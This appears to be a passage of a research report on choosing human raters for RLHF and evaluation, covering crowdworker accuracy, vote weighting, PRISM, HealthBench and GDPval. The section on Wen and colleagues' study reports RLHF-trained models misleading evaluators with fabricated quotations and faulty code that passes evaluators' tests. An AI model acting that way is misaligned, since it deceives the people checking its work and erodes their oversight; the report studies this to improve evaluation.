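The researchers' sample also included responses in simple and complex language, so it had only about 60 responses in each tone. The true error rates may therefore differ less between tones than the rates in the right-hand column do. But the researchers found errors in the assertive responses about 11 times as often as the crowdworkers did, and that gap is too large to be due to chance.

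The researchers weren't specialists in the subjects of the responses, and they knew what they were testing. Their main advantage over the crowdworkers was probably time. The crowdworkers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned 60 pence for each pair of responses, and their median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took them less than three minutes. In that time they had to look for seven kinds of error in each of the two responses.

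The crowdworkers were paying attention, at least by the usual measure. In an earlier round, Hosking and colleagues included responses that belonged to a different prompt, and crowdworkers scored these lower than the other response more than 97% of the time. A vendor using that check would have kept nearly all of the workers.

The crowdworkers also marked the misplaced responses as less factual, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. The researchers suspect that people form a general impression first and let it influence each separate judgement. If so, asking for a separate accuracy rating would help less than expected, because a rater who likes a response would also tend to rate it as accurate.

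A separate group of raters scored overall quality. Factual errors had little effect on their scores, while refusals to answer lowered them most. The correlation between assertiveness and quality was 0.68, which could mean that raters reward confidence or that better answers sound more confident.

Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same quality score. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness more than quality. The evidence is weak because the models differed in many other ways.

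### Training a model on flawed judgements

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared models before and after RLHF. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Reading the whole passage would take about 15 minutes, so they had to skim it and rely on the model's argument. In the programming task, they had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests on it.

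| Task | Source of the reward in training | Wrong answers that evaluators approved, before and after | Share of all judgements that were mistaken, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Earlier evaluators' judgements on the same kind of task | 41.0% to 65.1% | 42.9% to 58.5% |
| Reading | Users' choices on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models | 46.7% to 70.2% | 40.8% to 48.2% |
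| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% to 47.9% | 31.3% to 45.7% |

Evaluators' approval of wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading task and 18 on the programming task, while the models hardly became more accurate. In one case, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, more often than if they had guessed at random.

After training, the reading model defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing fabricated evidence. In one example it invented quotations full of statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree.

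For programming, the researchers based the reward on two simple tests, because evaluators in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The trained model then wrote faulty programs that passed the evaluators' own tests, which it had never seen. Its programs were also harder to read, which made evaluators more dependent on testing. One program passed every test the evaluator thought of but only 27% of the full set, while the untrained model's attempt at the same problem passed 58%.

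Most of the 35 evaluators on the reading task described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students, and the ten on the programming task were engineering and computer science students with Python experience. They weren't unqualified in the ordinary sense. They earned more for correct decisions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's. Wen and colleagues didn't compare evaluators of different ability, so the experiment can't show whether experts would have avoided these mistakes. It does suggest that skilled people make the same mistakes as unskilled people when they don't have time to use their skill.

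The flaws in the reward seem to have caused the problem, because models trained on the true answers became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often. But giving the people who supply the judgements more time may not be enough. The evaluators who judged answers for the first reading reward had no time limit, yet approval of wrong answers rose about as much as it did with Chatbot Arena.

The models in this experiment were small even for 2024. A stronger model would give fewer wrong answers to these questions, but it could probably argue better for its wrong answers.

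### When lay raters lean towards the wrong answer

To see how such mistakes affect a dataset, suppose it contains only pairs like the lisinopril one, in which the more confident response is wrong. Suppose also that an expert picks the right response 85% of the time and a lay rater 30%. These figures are invented, but the lay rater's is plausible, because evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment accepted 70% of the wrong answers from a model trained on Chatbot Arena preferences.

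If a share s of the ratings comes from lay raters and the rest from experts, the share of right choices in the data is:

0.85(1 − s) + 0.30s

This falls below 50% once s exceeds 0.35/0.55, or about 64%. Above that point, the reward model learns to score the wrong answer higher, even though experts may supply more than a third of the ratings.

Things are quite different if lay raters who don't know the answer simply guess. They then pick the right response 50% of the time, and the experts still decide which way the data lean. The score gaps below follow from the Bradley-Terry formula, and a positive gap favours the right response:

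| Share of lay raters | Right choices if they lean towards confidence | Score gap | Right choices if they guess | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 1.73 | 85% | 1.73 |
| 50% | 57.5% | 0.30 | 67.5% | 0.73 |
| 80% | 41% | −0.36 | 57% | 0.28 |
| All | 30% | −0.85 | 50% | 0 |

Guessing weakens the signal without reversing it, so a developer can compensate by buying more ratings, though this is expensive. With 80% guessers, a majority vote of about 135 raters would find the right response 95% of the time. But if 80% of raters lean towards confident responses, adding more ratings makes the majority vote more likely to be wrong.

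Majority votes among raters of one kind show the same thing:

| Raters per pair | Lay raters who are right 30% of the time | Guessers | Experts who are right 85% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 50% | 85% |
| 5 | 16% | 50% | 97% |
| 25 | 2% | 50% | Over 99% |

The developer couldn't detect the problem by measuring agreement between raters, because two of these lay raters agree 58% of the time, as often as two people who are each right 70% of the time.

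Overall accuracy can also hide the problem. Suppose the confident response is wrong in only 100 of 1,000 pairs, and lay raters are right on 90% of the other 900. Their overall accuracy is then 84%, which would look respectable in a vendor's report. A screening test of 20 pairs drawn from the same mixture would contain about two of the kind lay raters usually get wrong, and a candidate could miss both and still score 90%.

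Real raters presumably do some guessing and have some biases. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that inconsistent raters systematically skewed the ratings in two RLHF datasets. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The new verdicts weren't necessarily better, because harm is partly a matter of values, but developers can't assume that unreliable ratings will cancel out.

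### Simple tasks where a few lay raters match an expert

Adding lay raters makes their majority vote more accurate if each rater is right more often than not and their mistakes are independent. With raters who are right 70% of the time, a majority vote of five is right 84% of the time and a majority vote of 25 about 98%. Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) found a similar effect on five language tasks in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, which compared experts' labels with ten labels per item from Mechanical Turk workers.

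In one task, workers rated how much anger, fear, joy or other emotion a news headline expressed. A single worker agreed with the experts less than another expert did, but the average of four workers' ratings was as good as one expert's. The number of workers needed varied by emotion. Two were enough for anger, disgust or sadness, while surprise took nine, and for fear even ten didn't quite match an expert.

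In the other tasks, workers did the following:

- They scored how similar two words were, and their average correlated at 0.952 with the reference scores, against 0.958 in an earlier study.
- They decided whether one sentence followed from another, and a majority of ten was right 89.7% of the time. Experts had agreed with each other on 91% to 96% of such items.
- They said which of two events in a text happened first, and a majority was right 94% of the time.
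- They chose which sense of "president" a passage used, and disagreed with the expert label only once in 177 examples.

In that one disagreement, the expert had wrongly marked the Egyptian president as the head of a company, while nine of the ten workers chose a different sense. An expert working alone can make a mistake that nobody catches, and collecting several cheap labels is a good way to guard against this.

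Snow and colleagues also trained a simple program to recognise emotions in headlines. On five of the seven scales, the program performed better when trained on one set of workers' labels than on one expert's labels. Snow and colleagues suggest that each expert has a personal bias, whereas a set of labels from several workers mixes many biases. All 21,690 labels in the study cost $25.82.

These tasks suited lay raters because they required only a knowledge of ordinary English. A lay rater can recognize the emotion in a headline more easily than a wrong dose hidden by fluent prose. The researchers chose tasks they thought non-experts could do naturally or learn, so the results don't show that four generalists equal one doctor on a medical question.

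Their method for handling unreliable workers is more widely useful. They tested each worker on items with expert labels and then weighted the worker's votes. In the simplest version, the weight is:

log(accuracy / (1 − accuracy))

A worker who is right 85% of the time gets a weight of 1.73, and one who guesses gets 0. A worker who is right 30% of the time gets −0.85, so the method counts that worker's vote for the opposite answer. This kind of weighting raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points on the sentence task and 3.4 points on the event-ordering task.

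On the invented lisinopril-type pairs, reversing the majority vote of five lay raters would raise accuracy from 16% to 84%, but the developer would first have to know which pairs were of that type. The same raters are right 90% of the time on ordinary pairs, so a single weight based on their overall accuracy would be positive. Their votes would then usually favor the wrong response on lisinopril-type pairs, where they do the most damage.

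Many developers couldn't weight labels by rater, because they no longer know who gave which label. *REALM* (2026) notes that most projects combine the labels on example responses by majority vote and discard the raters' identities before training. It proposes a training method that uses those identities to allow for differences in expertise without needing items with known answers, which would save a lot of money. But without known answers, a method has to infer expertise from patterns in the labels, so it could discount a lone expert, as NVIDIA's filtering can.

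### Whose preferences should count

Some questions have no right answer for experts to know, so choosing experts to rate the responses would be a mistake. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, most of whom had no special training in AI. Participants could talk to chatbots about anything, but the researchers encouraged them to raise personal values and controversial subjects. For each opening message, participants saw up to four responses from a pool of 21 models and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers gave them no guidelines on what made a response good.

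The ranking of the models depended on who did the rating. Llama 7B fell seven places when the researchers counted only participants in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven when they counted only those in Africa. This was partly because participants asked about different things, but even those who asked the same question differed in their ratings. For example, 14 participants, half of them religious, asked whether God exists and rated the responses differently.

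Kirk and colleagues then simulated a developer who lets a small group choose one model for everybody. They drew groups at random from samples that roughly matched the US and British populations, took each group's favourite model, and checked how well the whole population had rated it. Groups of 10 chose a worse model more often than groups of 100. When only men chose, the result was usually worse for the American sample as a whole. When 100 white participants chose, the average across the American sample looked slightly better than with a representative group, but people who weren't white were worse off.

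Even the most popular model was the top choice of only 45% of the Americans who saw it alongside three others. No way of selecting raters would produce a model that most people prefer, so a developer has to either decide how much weight to give each group or let users choose for themselves.

These results are a strong argument against OpenAI's early practice of selecting raters by their agreement with its researchers, at least on contested questions. Forty people selected this way can be very consistent and still prefer a model that much of the public dislikes. Requiring a doctorate would probably narrow the panel further. PRISM is also limited, because all the participants spoke English and the sample still leaned towards white, Western and educated people.

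Letting ordinary people decide is compatible with relying on experts for facts, because ordinary people want the facts to be right. Before seeing any responses, participants rated how important different qualities were to them. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89 out of 100, with little disagreement. The importance of a chatbot sharing their values averaged 54, with answers spread across the whole scale. If a lay rater picks a response with the wrong dose of lisinopril, a doctor who corrects that choice is giving the rater the accuracy they say they want.

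Kirk and colleagues also point out that people who lack information can prefer things that are against their own interests. Their example is users who like chatbots that act human, despite evidence of harm. Endorsement may be another example, since a user with a grievance could easily enjoy a reply that takes their side but makes the quarrel worse.

### Which judgements need subject knowledge

A developer needs raters with subject knowledge when an ordinary rater could not find a mistake by reading the response and checking the sources they have time for. Anyone who reads carefully can see refusals, repetition and ignored instructions. In Hosking and colleagues' study, crowdworkers' chance-corrected agreement was 0.94 on whether a response was a refusal but only 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error.

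Catching many factual errors takes time more than a degree, since a generalist can look up a dose if the deadline allows it. Knowledge matters most when nothing in the response prompts a search, as with a missing warning about pregnancy or a faulty program that passes every obvious test. To catch these errors, a developer needs a doctor or an experienced programmer who also has enough time. The Python students in Wen and colleagues' study had relevant skills but still approved nearly half of the trained model's faulty programs.

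Raters who judge taste or values need to be selected differently. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* distinguishes between raters who provide evidence about a matter of fact and raters who have the authority to decide how a chatbot should behave. Raters who provide evidence should know the subject, while those with authority should represent the people the chatbot affects. A general reader needs no qualification to say that they prefer plain prose.

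One response often requires both kinds of judgement. For the lisinopril question, doctors could first reject any response with a wrong dose or a missing warning. Patients could then choose among the rest based on clarity and tone. Lay raters' preference for confident, readable answers would do little harm because doctors would already have removed the dangerous ones.

Experts are expensive, so a developer also has to decide which responses to send them. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which compares how people and language models label texts, suggests using disagreement among several models to find the difficult texts. Experts agreed with each other 93% of the time on texts where the models mostly agreed, and 60% of the time where the models disagreed. Agreement among careful non-experts dropped similarly.

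The method would miss any error that all the models share, so a developer would still need to send experts a random sample of the apparently easy cases. And if experts agree on only 60% of the hard cases, one expert's opinion isn't enough to settle them.

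## Physicians and other professionals as raters in HealthBench and GDPval

OpenAI used qualified professionals as raters in two large projects published in 2025. For HealthBench, a test of chatbots' health advice, physicians wrote the criteria and a model applied them. For GDPval, people from 44 occupations compared AI models' work with the work of experienced colleagues. Both projects used the ratings to evaluate finished models, not to train them. They also measured how often the professionals agreed with one another, which is a good guide to how far being qualified leads raters to the same judgment.

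### HealthBench's physicians and their criteria

HealthBench's 262 physicians had practised in 60 countries and covered 26 specialties and 49 languages, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. The article doesn't explain how OpenAI vetted them. National Law Review's *HealthBench* reports that the physicians helped decide what to measure, wrote the rubrics and checked the model's grading.

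HealthBench has 5,000 conversations in which a chatbot talks to a patient or a clinician. OpenAI generated some of them artificially and took others from sessions in which people tried to make models fail. It favoured difficult conversations. The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, about ten per conversation. Physicians wrote most of these criteria for a single conversation each, much as Mercor's Alice Chiao does for her own cases. They also agreed on 34 "consensus criteria" for behaviour that matters in many conversations, such as recognising an emergency.

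Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for an open-source version of the test, lists 39% of the criteria under completeness and 33% under accuracy. The rest cover awareness of context, communication and following instructions. A chatbot can therefore lose more points for omissions than for errors, depending on how many points each criterion carries.

Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. *GAPS* (2025), which proposes a rival medical test, objects that physicians chose the criteria and points without giving a transparent reason for ranking one criterion above another. The complaint is fair, because two competent doctors could agree that a wrong dose is serious, yet one could give it −5 and the other −9.

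### From one criterion to a score

A grading model, GPT-4.1 in OpenAI's version, reads the conversation, the response and a single criterion, and decides whether the response meets it. It then repeats this for every other criterion. The rubric below extends the earlier one for lisinopril with a penalty, again with invented points:

| Criterion | Points | Response A, 10 mg | Response B, 40 mg |
|---|---|---|---|
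| Gives 10 milligrams once a day as the usual starting dose for an adult | +5 | 5 | 0 |
| Says that some patients need a lower starting dose | +3 | 0 | 0 |
| Suggests less salt or more exercise | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| Recommends a starting dose above 10 milligrams | −8 | 0 | −8 |
| Points earned | | 5 | −7 |
| Score | | 0.56 | −0.78 |

The score is the points earned divided by the positive points available, which are 9 here. The grader finds the 10 milligrams in Response A and marks the criterion in the top row as met. That earns 5 points, which adds 0.56 to the score. If the grader missed the figure, Response A would score 0.

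The penalty matters just as much, because without it Response B would score 0.11 and look unhelpful rather than dangerous. But HealthBench averages scores across all conversations, so good answers can hide a dangerous one. A chatbot that gave two answers like A and one like B would average 0.11, the same as a chatbot that recommended exercise three times and never mentioned a dose.

### How the grader compares with physicians

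To check the grader, OpenAI had physicians decide whether responses met the consensus criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses the resulting 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians. They cover 29,511 cases, each pairing one response with one criterion, and 94% of cases have judgements from exactly two physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

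Physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, so two people marking it as met at random at that rate would agree in about 65% of cases. Corrected for chance, like the earlier figures for OpenAI and Anthropic, the physicians' agreement is only about 0.36, which is closer to the 0.26 between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers than to the 0.54 in OpenAI's second summarisation project. The tasks differ too much for a ranking, but the physicians evidently weren't close to unanimous despite their medical training.

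OpenAI compared GPT-4.1 with the physicians using macro F1. The F1 score for "met" combines the share of the grader's "met" verdicts that the physicians agreed with and the share of the physicians' "met" verdicts that the grader also gave. Macro F1 averages this score with the equivalent one for "not met", so a grader can't do well by passing everything. A grader that always answered "met" would match 77% of the physicians' judgements but get a macro F1 of only 0.44.

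GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of the medical summaries that Google shows with its search results, repeated the check on 3,000 cases and got 0.707, so the figure is reproducible. If every case had two physicians, using one's judgements to predict the other's would give roughly 0.68. GPT-4.1 therefore does about as well as a physician on this measure. Borgohain and Mariathas also report agreement of 55% to 75%, both between physicians and between physicians and the model. That range probably refers to macro F1, because the physicians gave identical verdicts in at least 70% of cases in every part of the test.

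The check covered only the 34 consensus criteria, not the tens of thousands that physicians wrote for individual conversations. The grader may do better on those specific criteria, because it is presumably easier to decide whether an answer gives 10 milligrams than whether it hedges appropriately, but the agreement figures can't confirm this.

Using a different model as the grader can also change the score. The Inspect Evals version of HealthBench uses the cheaper GPT-4o mini by default. With that grader, OpenAI's o3 model scored 0.51 on 250 of the conversations, compared with 0.60 in OpenAI's own test. GPT-4o, however, scored 0.32 on the full set with either grader. Both versions used the same physician-written rubrics, so developers should compare HealthBench scores only when the same model did the grading.

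### Why physicians disagree

Two physicians may disagree because medicine has no settled answer, practice varies from place to place, the criterion is vague, or one of them made a mistake.

Real medical uncertainty seems to matter less than one might expect. In a separate process, physicians had labelled some of the prompts by the kind of uncertainty they involved:

| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases on which physicians disagreed |
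|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only real medical ambiguity | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Physicians can evidently agree that an answer handles an open medical question well, perhaps because they agree that it should admit the uncertainty. They have more trouble agreeing when the user leaves out information. The lisinopril question, for example, doesn't mention the user's age, kidney function or other medicines. One doctor might accept 10 milligrams as the standard answer, while another might call any figure premature until the chatbot has asked about these. But missing context explains only part of the disagreement, since these labels account for only about 3% of the variation in it.

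Borgohain and Mariathas did not compare physicians from different countries, but they found that the identity of the physician explained just 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. That figure would be higher if doctors in some countries were much stricter overall. Local practice could still affect particular cases. For example, a doctor whose patients live hours from a hospital may reasonably want a chatbot to give different advice about chest pain than a doctor in central London would.

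Vague criteria should also cause disagreement. *ExecRubrics* (2026) notes that they can lead raters to interpret a rubric differently or fall back on a general impression. "Gives safe advice about dosing" leaves much more room for this than "gives 10 milligrams once a day". In the HealthBench data, criteria that called for value judgements produced more disagreement, but the wording of the criteria explained only about 1% of the disagreement. This is a fairly weak test of how much better wording could help, because it compared just 34 criteria and used language models to decide which ones involved values.

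Mistakes are the hardest to measure. No physician judged the same case twice, so there is no way to tell a momentary slip from a settled opinion. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined biopsies with atypia, a borderline abnormality, and agreed with their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. If HealthBench's physicians were similarly inconsistent on borderline responses, a good part of their disagreement would be due to chance.

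Stricter selection would hardly have reduced disagreement among the physicians. Seven of them had unusual patterns of judgement, but removing all their verdicts lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Physicians also agreed no more often when they appeared to be judging cases in their own specialty. Borgohain and Mariathas had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases they had judged, so they could have missed a real benefit from matching physicians to cases.

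### What a medical credential rules out

Doctors are much less likely than lay raters to make some mistakes. Few doctors would accept 40 milligrams as an ordinary starting dose of lisinopril, and most would notice a missing pregnancy warning, which lay raters tend to overlook. But doctors who all reject that dose can still disagree about whether a short answer needs to mention diuretics, or should send the user to a clinic before discussing doses.

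Doctors' own answers show how far reasonable medical opinion can be from a rubric, even one written by other doctors:

| Test | Doctors' answers, out of 100 | Models' answers, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 13 | 49 with models from April 2025 |
| HealthBench Professional | 43.7 | 36.1 to 59.0 |
| ClinConsensus | 34.0 | 39.6 to 52.1 |

OpenAI released HealthBench Professional in April 2026. At least three physicians wrote and revised each of its rubrics, according to the summary of *HealthBench Professional*. The doctors who answered its questions had unlimited time and web access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. For *ClinConsensus*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) had 141 licensed physicians build a Chinese test of 2,500 cases with 30 criteria each. Other physicians answered 285 of the cases and met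 about 10 of the 30 criteria on average.

Higher rubric scores don't show that the models are better doctors. The rubrics reward completeness, so a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion, and busy clinicians write briefly. In *WHBench* (2026), a test on women's health, the experts' answers averaged 94 words, while models typically write 200 to 500. For ClinConsensus, most of the physicians who wrote or scored answers were residents, who are still in specialist training. GPT-5.1 graded its model answers, while physicians graded the answers written by doctors.

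Because the doctors scored low, Zheng and colleagues sensibly did not require a perfect 30 out of 30. They added a second score that gives a response no credit unless it meets at least 10 criteria. The models scored between 17.8 and 32.9 out of 100 on this measure. It favors answers that cover a case reasonably well over answers that meet only a few criteria. But every criterion counts equally, so a response could miss a dangerous error and still pass.

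The word "expert" covers a range of knowledge. *WHBench* lists its panel's credentials and years of practice, and the panel includes gynaecologists and fertility nurses as well as orthopaedic surgeons with general medical training. The surgeons are qualified doctors, but a developer with a question about fertility drugs would probably prefer to ask a fertility nurse.

### GDPval's professionals

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,320 tasks based on real work, such as a legal memo, a sales forecast or an engineering design. Every expert needed at least four years' experience in the occupation (the average was 14) and a CV that showed recognition, promotion and management responsibility. Candidates also had to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of applicants to write tasks.

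GDPval's selection process was much stricter than anything OpenAI did for InstructGPT. The InstructGPT test measured agreement with researchers, who couldn't have set the standard for an estate agent's or a nurse's work. GDPval instead relied on the experts' careers and on the judgment of other professionals. At least three people reviewed each task, including someone from the same occupation, and the researchers promoted experts to reviewer if their tasks were consistently good.

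OpenAI had additional professionals grade 220 of the tasks. Each grader saw the request, any reference files and two or more unlabeled pieces of work, one of them by a human professional, then ranked the work and explained the ranking. Each model attempted every task three times, and three experts graded each attempt. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human's work in 47.6% of comparisons. That figure dates from 2025 and is a poor guide to current models.

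The comparison was not completely blind. OpenAI removed the models' names from the files but did not edit the work itself. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its name. An expert with strong feelings about AI could sometimes have guessed which work came from a model and marked it down.

GDPval's experts scored 70.8% for agreement with one another, about the same as the 72.6% for InstructGPT's contractors, but the two figures use different measures. GDPval scores a win for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and agreement is one minus the gap between two experts' scores. An expert who calls a tie therefore counts as half agreeing with one who picks a winner. If experts chose at random, calling a tie a third of the time and favouring neither side otherwise, their agreement would be 56%. Actual agreement was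 well above that, but a single expert's verdict is still not very reliable.

Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts from the same occupation to review a sample of GPT-5's work that had lost to a human's. These experts judged GPT-5's work better in about 23% of cases. Most often, they called it acceptable but weaker than the human's. They rated roughly 29% as bad or worse, including about 3% as catastrophic, for example because it contained a wrong diagnosis.

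Some of this disagreement comes from combining different qualities in one verdict, which was also a problem with Google's ratings. Experts considered appearance and style as well as correctness. Claude did especially well on layout and GPT-5 on accuracy. Two qualified accountants may disagree about a tidy spreadsheet with a small mistake. One may prefer it because she has to show a client something tomorrow, while the other rejects it for the mistake.

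OpenAI also built an automated grader based on GPT-5, which agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, about five points less than the experts agreed with each other. Random choices would score at least 50%, so this gap is about a quarter of the experts' advantage over chance. The grader agreed less with experts about work by OpenAI's stronger models, possibly because models tend to favour their own output. Patwardhan and colleagues didn't consider it a full substitute for experts.

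### What expert rating costs

Experts took an average of 109 minutes to grade a GDPval task for the first time, which comes to $86 at the median wage for the occupation. Testing one model on 220 tasks, with three attempts per task and three experts grading each attempt, takes 1,980 comparisons. If each comparison took as long as a first review, the grading would take about 3,600 hours and cost about $170,000. Experts probably graded faster when they saw a task again, but people with 14 years' experience earn more than the median, so the actual cost could be higher or lower.

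Reviewing and redoing a model's work can cancel most of the savings from using it. GPT-5 did the GDPval tasks for about 1/474 of what a professional would cost. When Patwardhan and colleagues added the cost of an expert's review and of redoing inadequate work, the whole process was only 1.18 times cheaper than having the professional do the task from the start.

Comparing two short medical answers is much cheaper. At $180 an hour, a doctor who spends ten minutes on a pair costs $30. Having doctors judge all 1.4 million comparisons that Meta collected for Llama 2 would cost about $43 million and take 118 of them a year of full-time work. But most of those comparisons don't need a doctor. Borgohain and Mariathas cite OpenAI's estimate that just over 5% of ChatGPT messages concern health. If the same share of Meta's comparisons did, six doctors could judge them in a year for about $2.1 million.

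Developers could therefore afford to have experts rate many responses, provided they can identify which prompts need an expert and send them to the right one. A question about a drug dose is easy to recognise and send to a doctor, but the need for a doctor is harder to spot in a request for a meal plan from someone who mentions halfway through that they take warfarin, a blood thinner that interacts with some foods.

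Other work is difficult to send to outside experts. GDPval covers only occupations that mostly involve computers, and it leaves out tasks that depend on personal data, a company's own software, conversations with colleagues or extensive unwritten knowledge. Its instructions are also unusually complete. When the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it had trouble working out the context. The experts' verdicts therefore apply to well-defined assignments, which are only part of most jobs.

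### How a rubric extends an expert's judgement

Grading one model on all of HealthBench requires about 48,500 decisions, each on a single criterion. At a minute per decision, physicians would need more than 800 hours for each model. Instead, they only had to write the criteria once, as with the earlier rubric for lisinopril.

Other researchers can reuse HealthBench's criteria. *Does the Citation Matter?* applied 41,180 of them to 3,474 of Google's medical summaries, although the physicians had written the criteria for chatbot conversations. About 15% were consensus criteria and each of the rest was specific to one conversation, so this worked only because the researchers gave Google the original HealthBench questions.

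Developers can also save experts' time by having a language model draft new rubrics. For *MedRealMM* (2026), a test based on Chinese online consultations, physicians point out missing criteria, wrong weights and overlooked risks in each draft. The model revises the draft after each round of comments until the physicians have no more changes. However, a doctor who reads a plausible draft may not notice what is missing. It would be safer for the doctor to write down the most important points before seeing the draft.

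For ClinConsensus, Zheng and colleagues used about 52,000 physicians' decisions to train a small model, Qwen3-8B, to judge whether a response meets a criterion. They still used GPT-5.1 as the main grader, partly so that the benchmark wouldn't depend on a model trained on its own labels.

### Whether expert preferences train a better chatbot

HealthBench and GDPval can show that one chatbot gives better health advice or writes better legal memos than another. Neither project trained one chatbot on preference pairs from doctors or lawyers and another on pairs from generalists, so their results don't show whether the professionals' pairs would produce a better chatbot. The physician-trained grader in ClinConsensus isn't evidence of this either, because it was trained only to apply rubrics.

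The figures for ChatGPT for Clinicians, a newer product that OpenAI developed with hundreds of medical advisers, don't isolate the effect of physicians' judgements. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 on HealthBench Professional inside the product and 48.1 without it. The Decoder reports that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 model responses, but the product also has a search function for medical literature. According to The Decoder, it's unclear how much of the gain comes from the clinical setup and how much from the way OpenAI built the test.

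A fair experiment would give doctors and generalists the same budget, not the same number of pairs. One ten-minute comparison by a doctor at $180 an hour costs about as much as 11 by generalists at $16 an hour. Suppose the doctor picks the right response 85% of the time and the generalists make independent mistakes. If each generalist is right 70% of the time, a majority of the 11 is right 92% of the time, so the generalists are better value. If each is right only 60% of the time, the majority is right 75% of the time, and the doctor is better value. Neither result applies to pairs like the lisinopril one, where generalists may make the same mistake.
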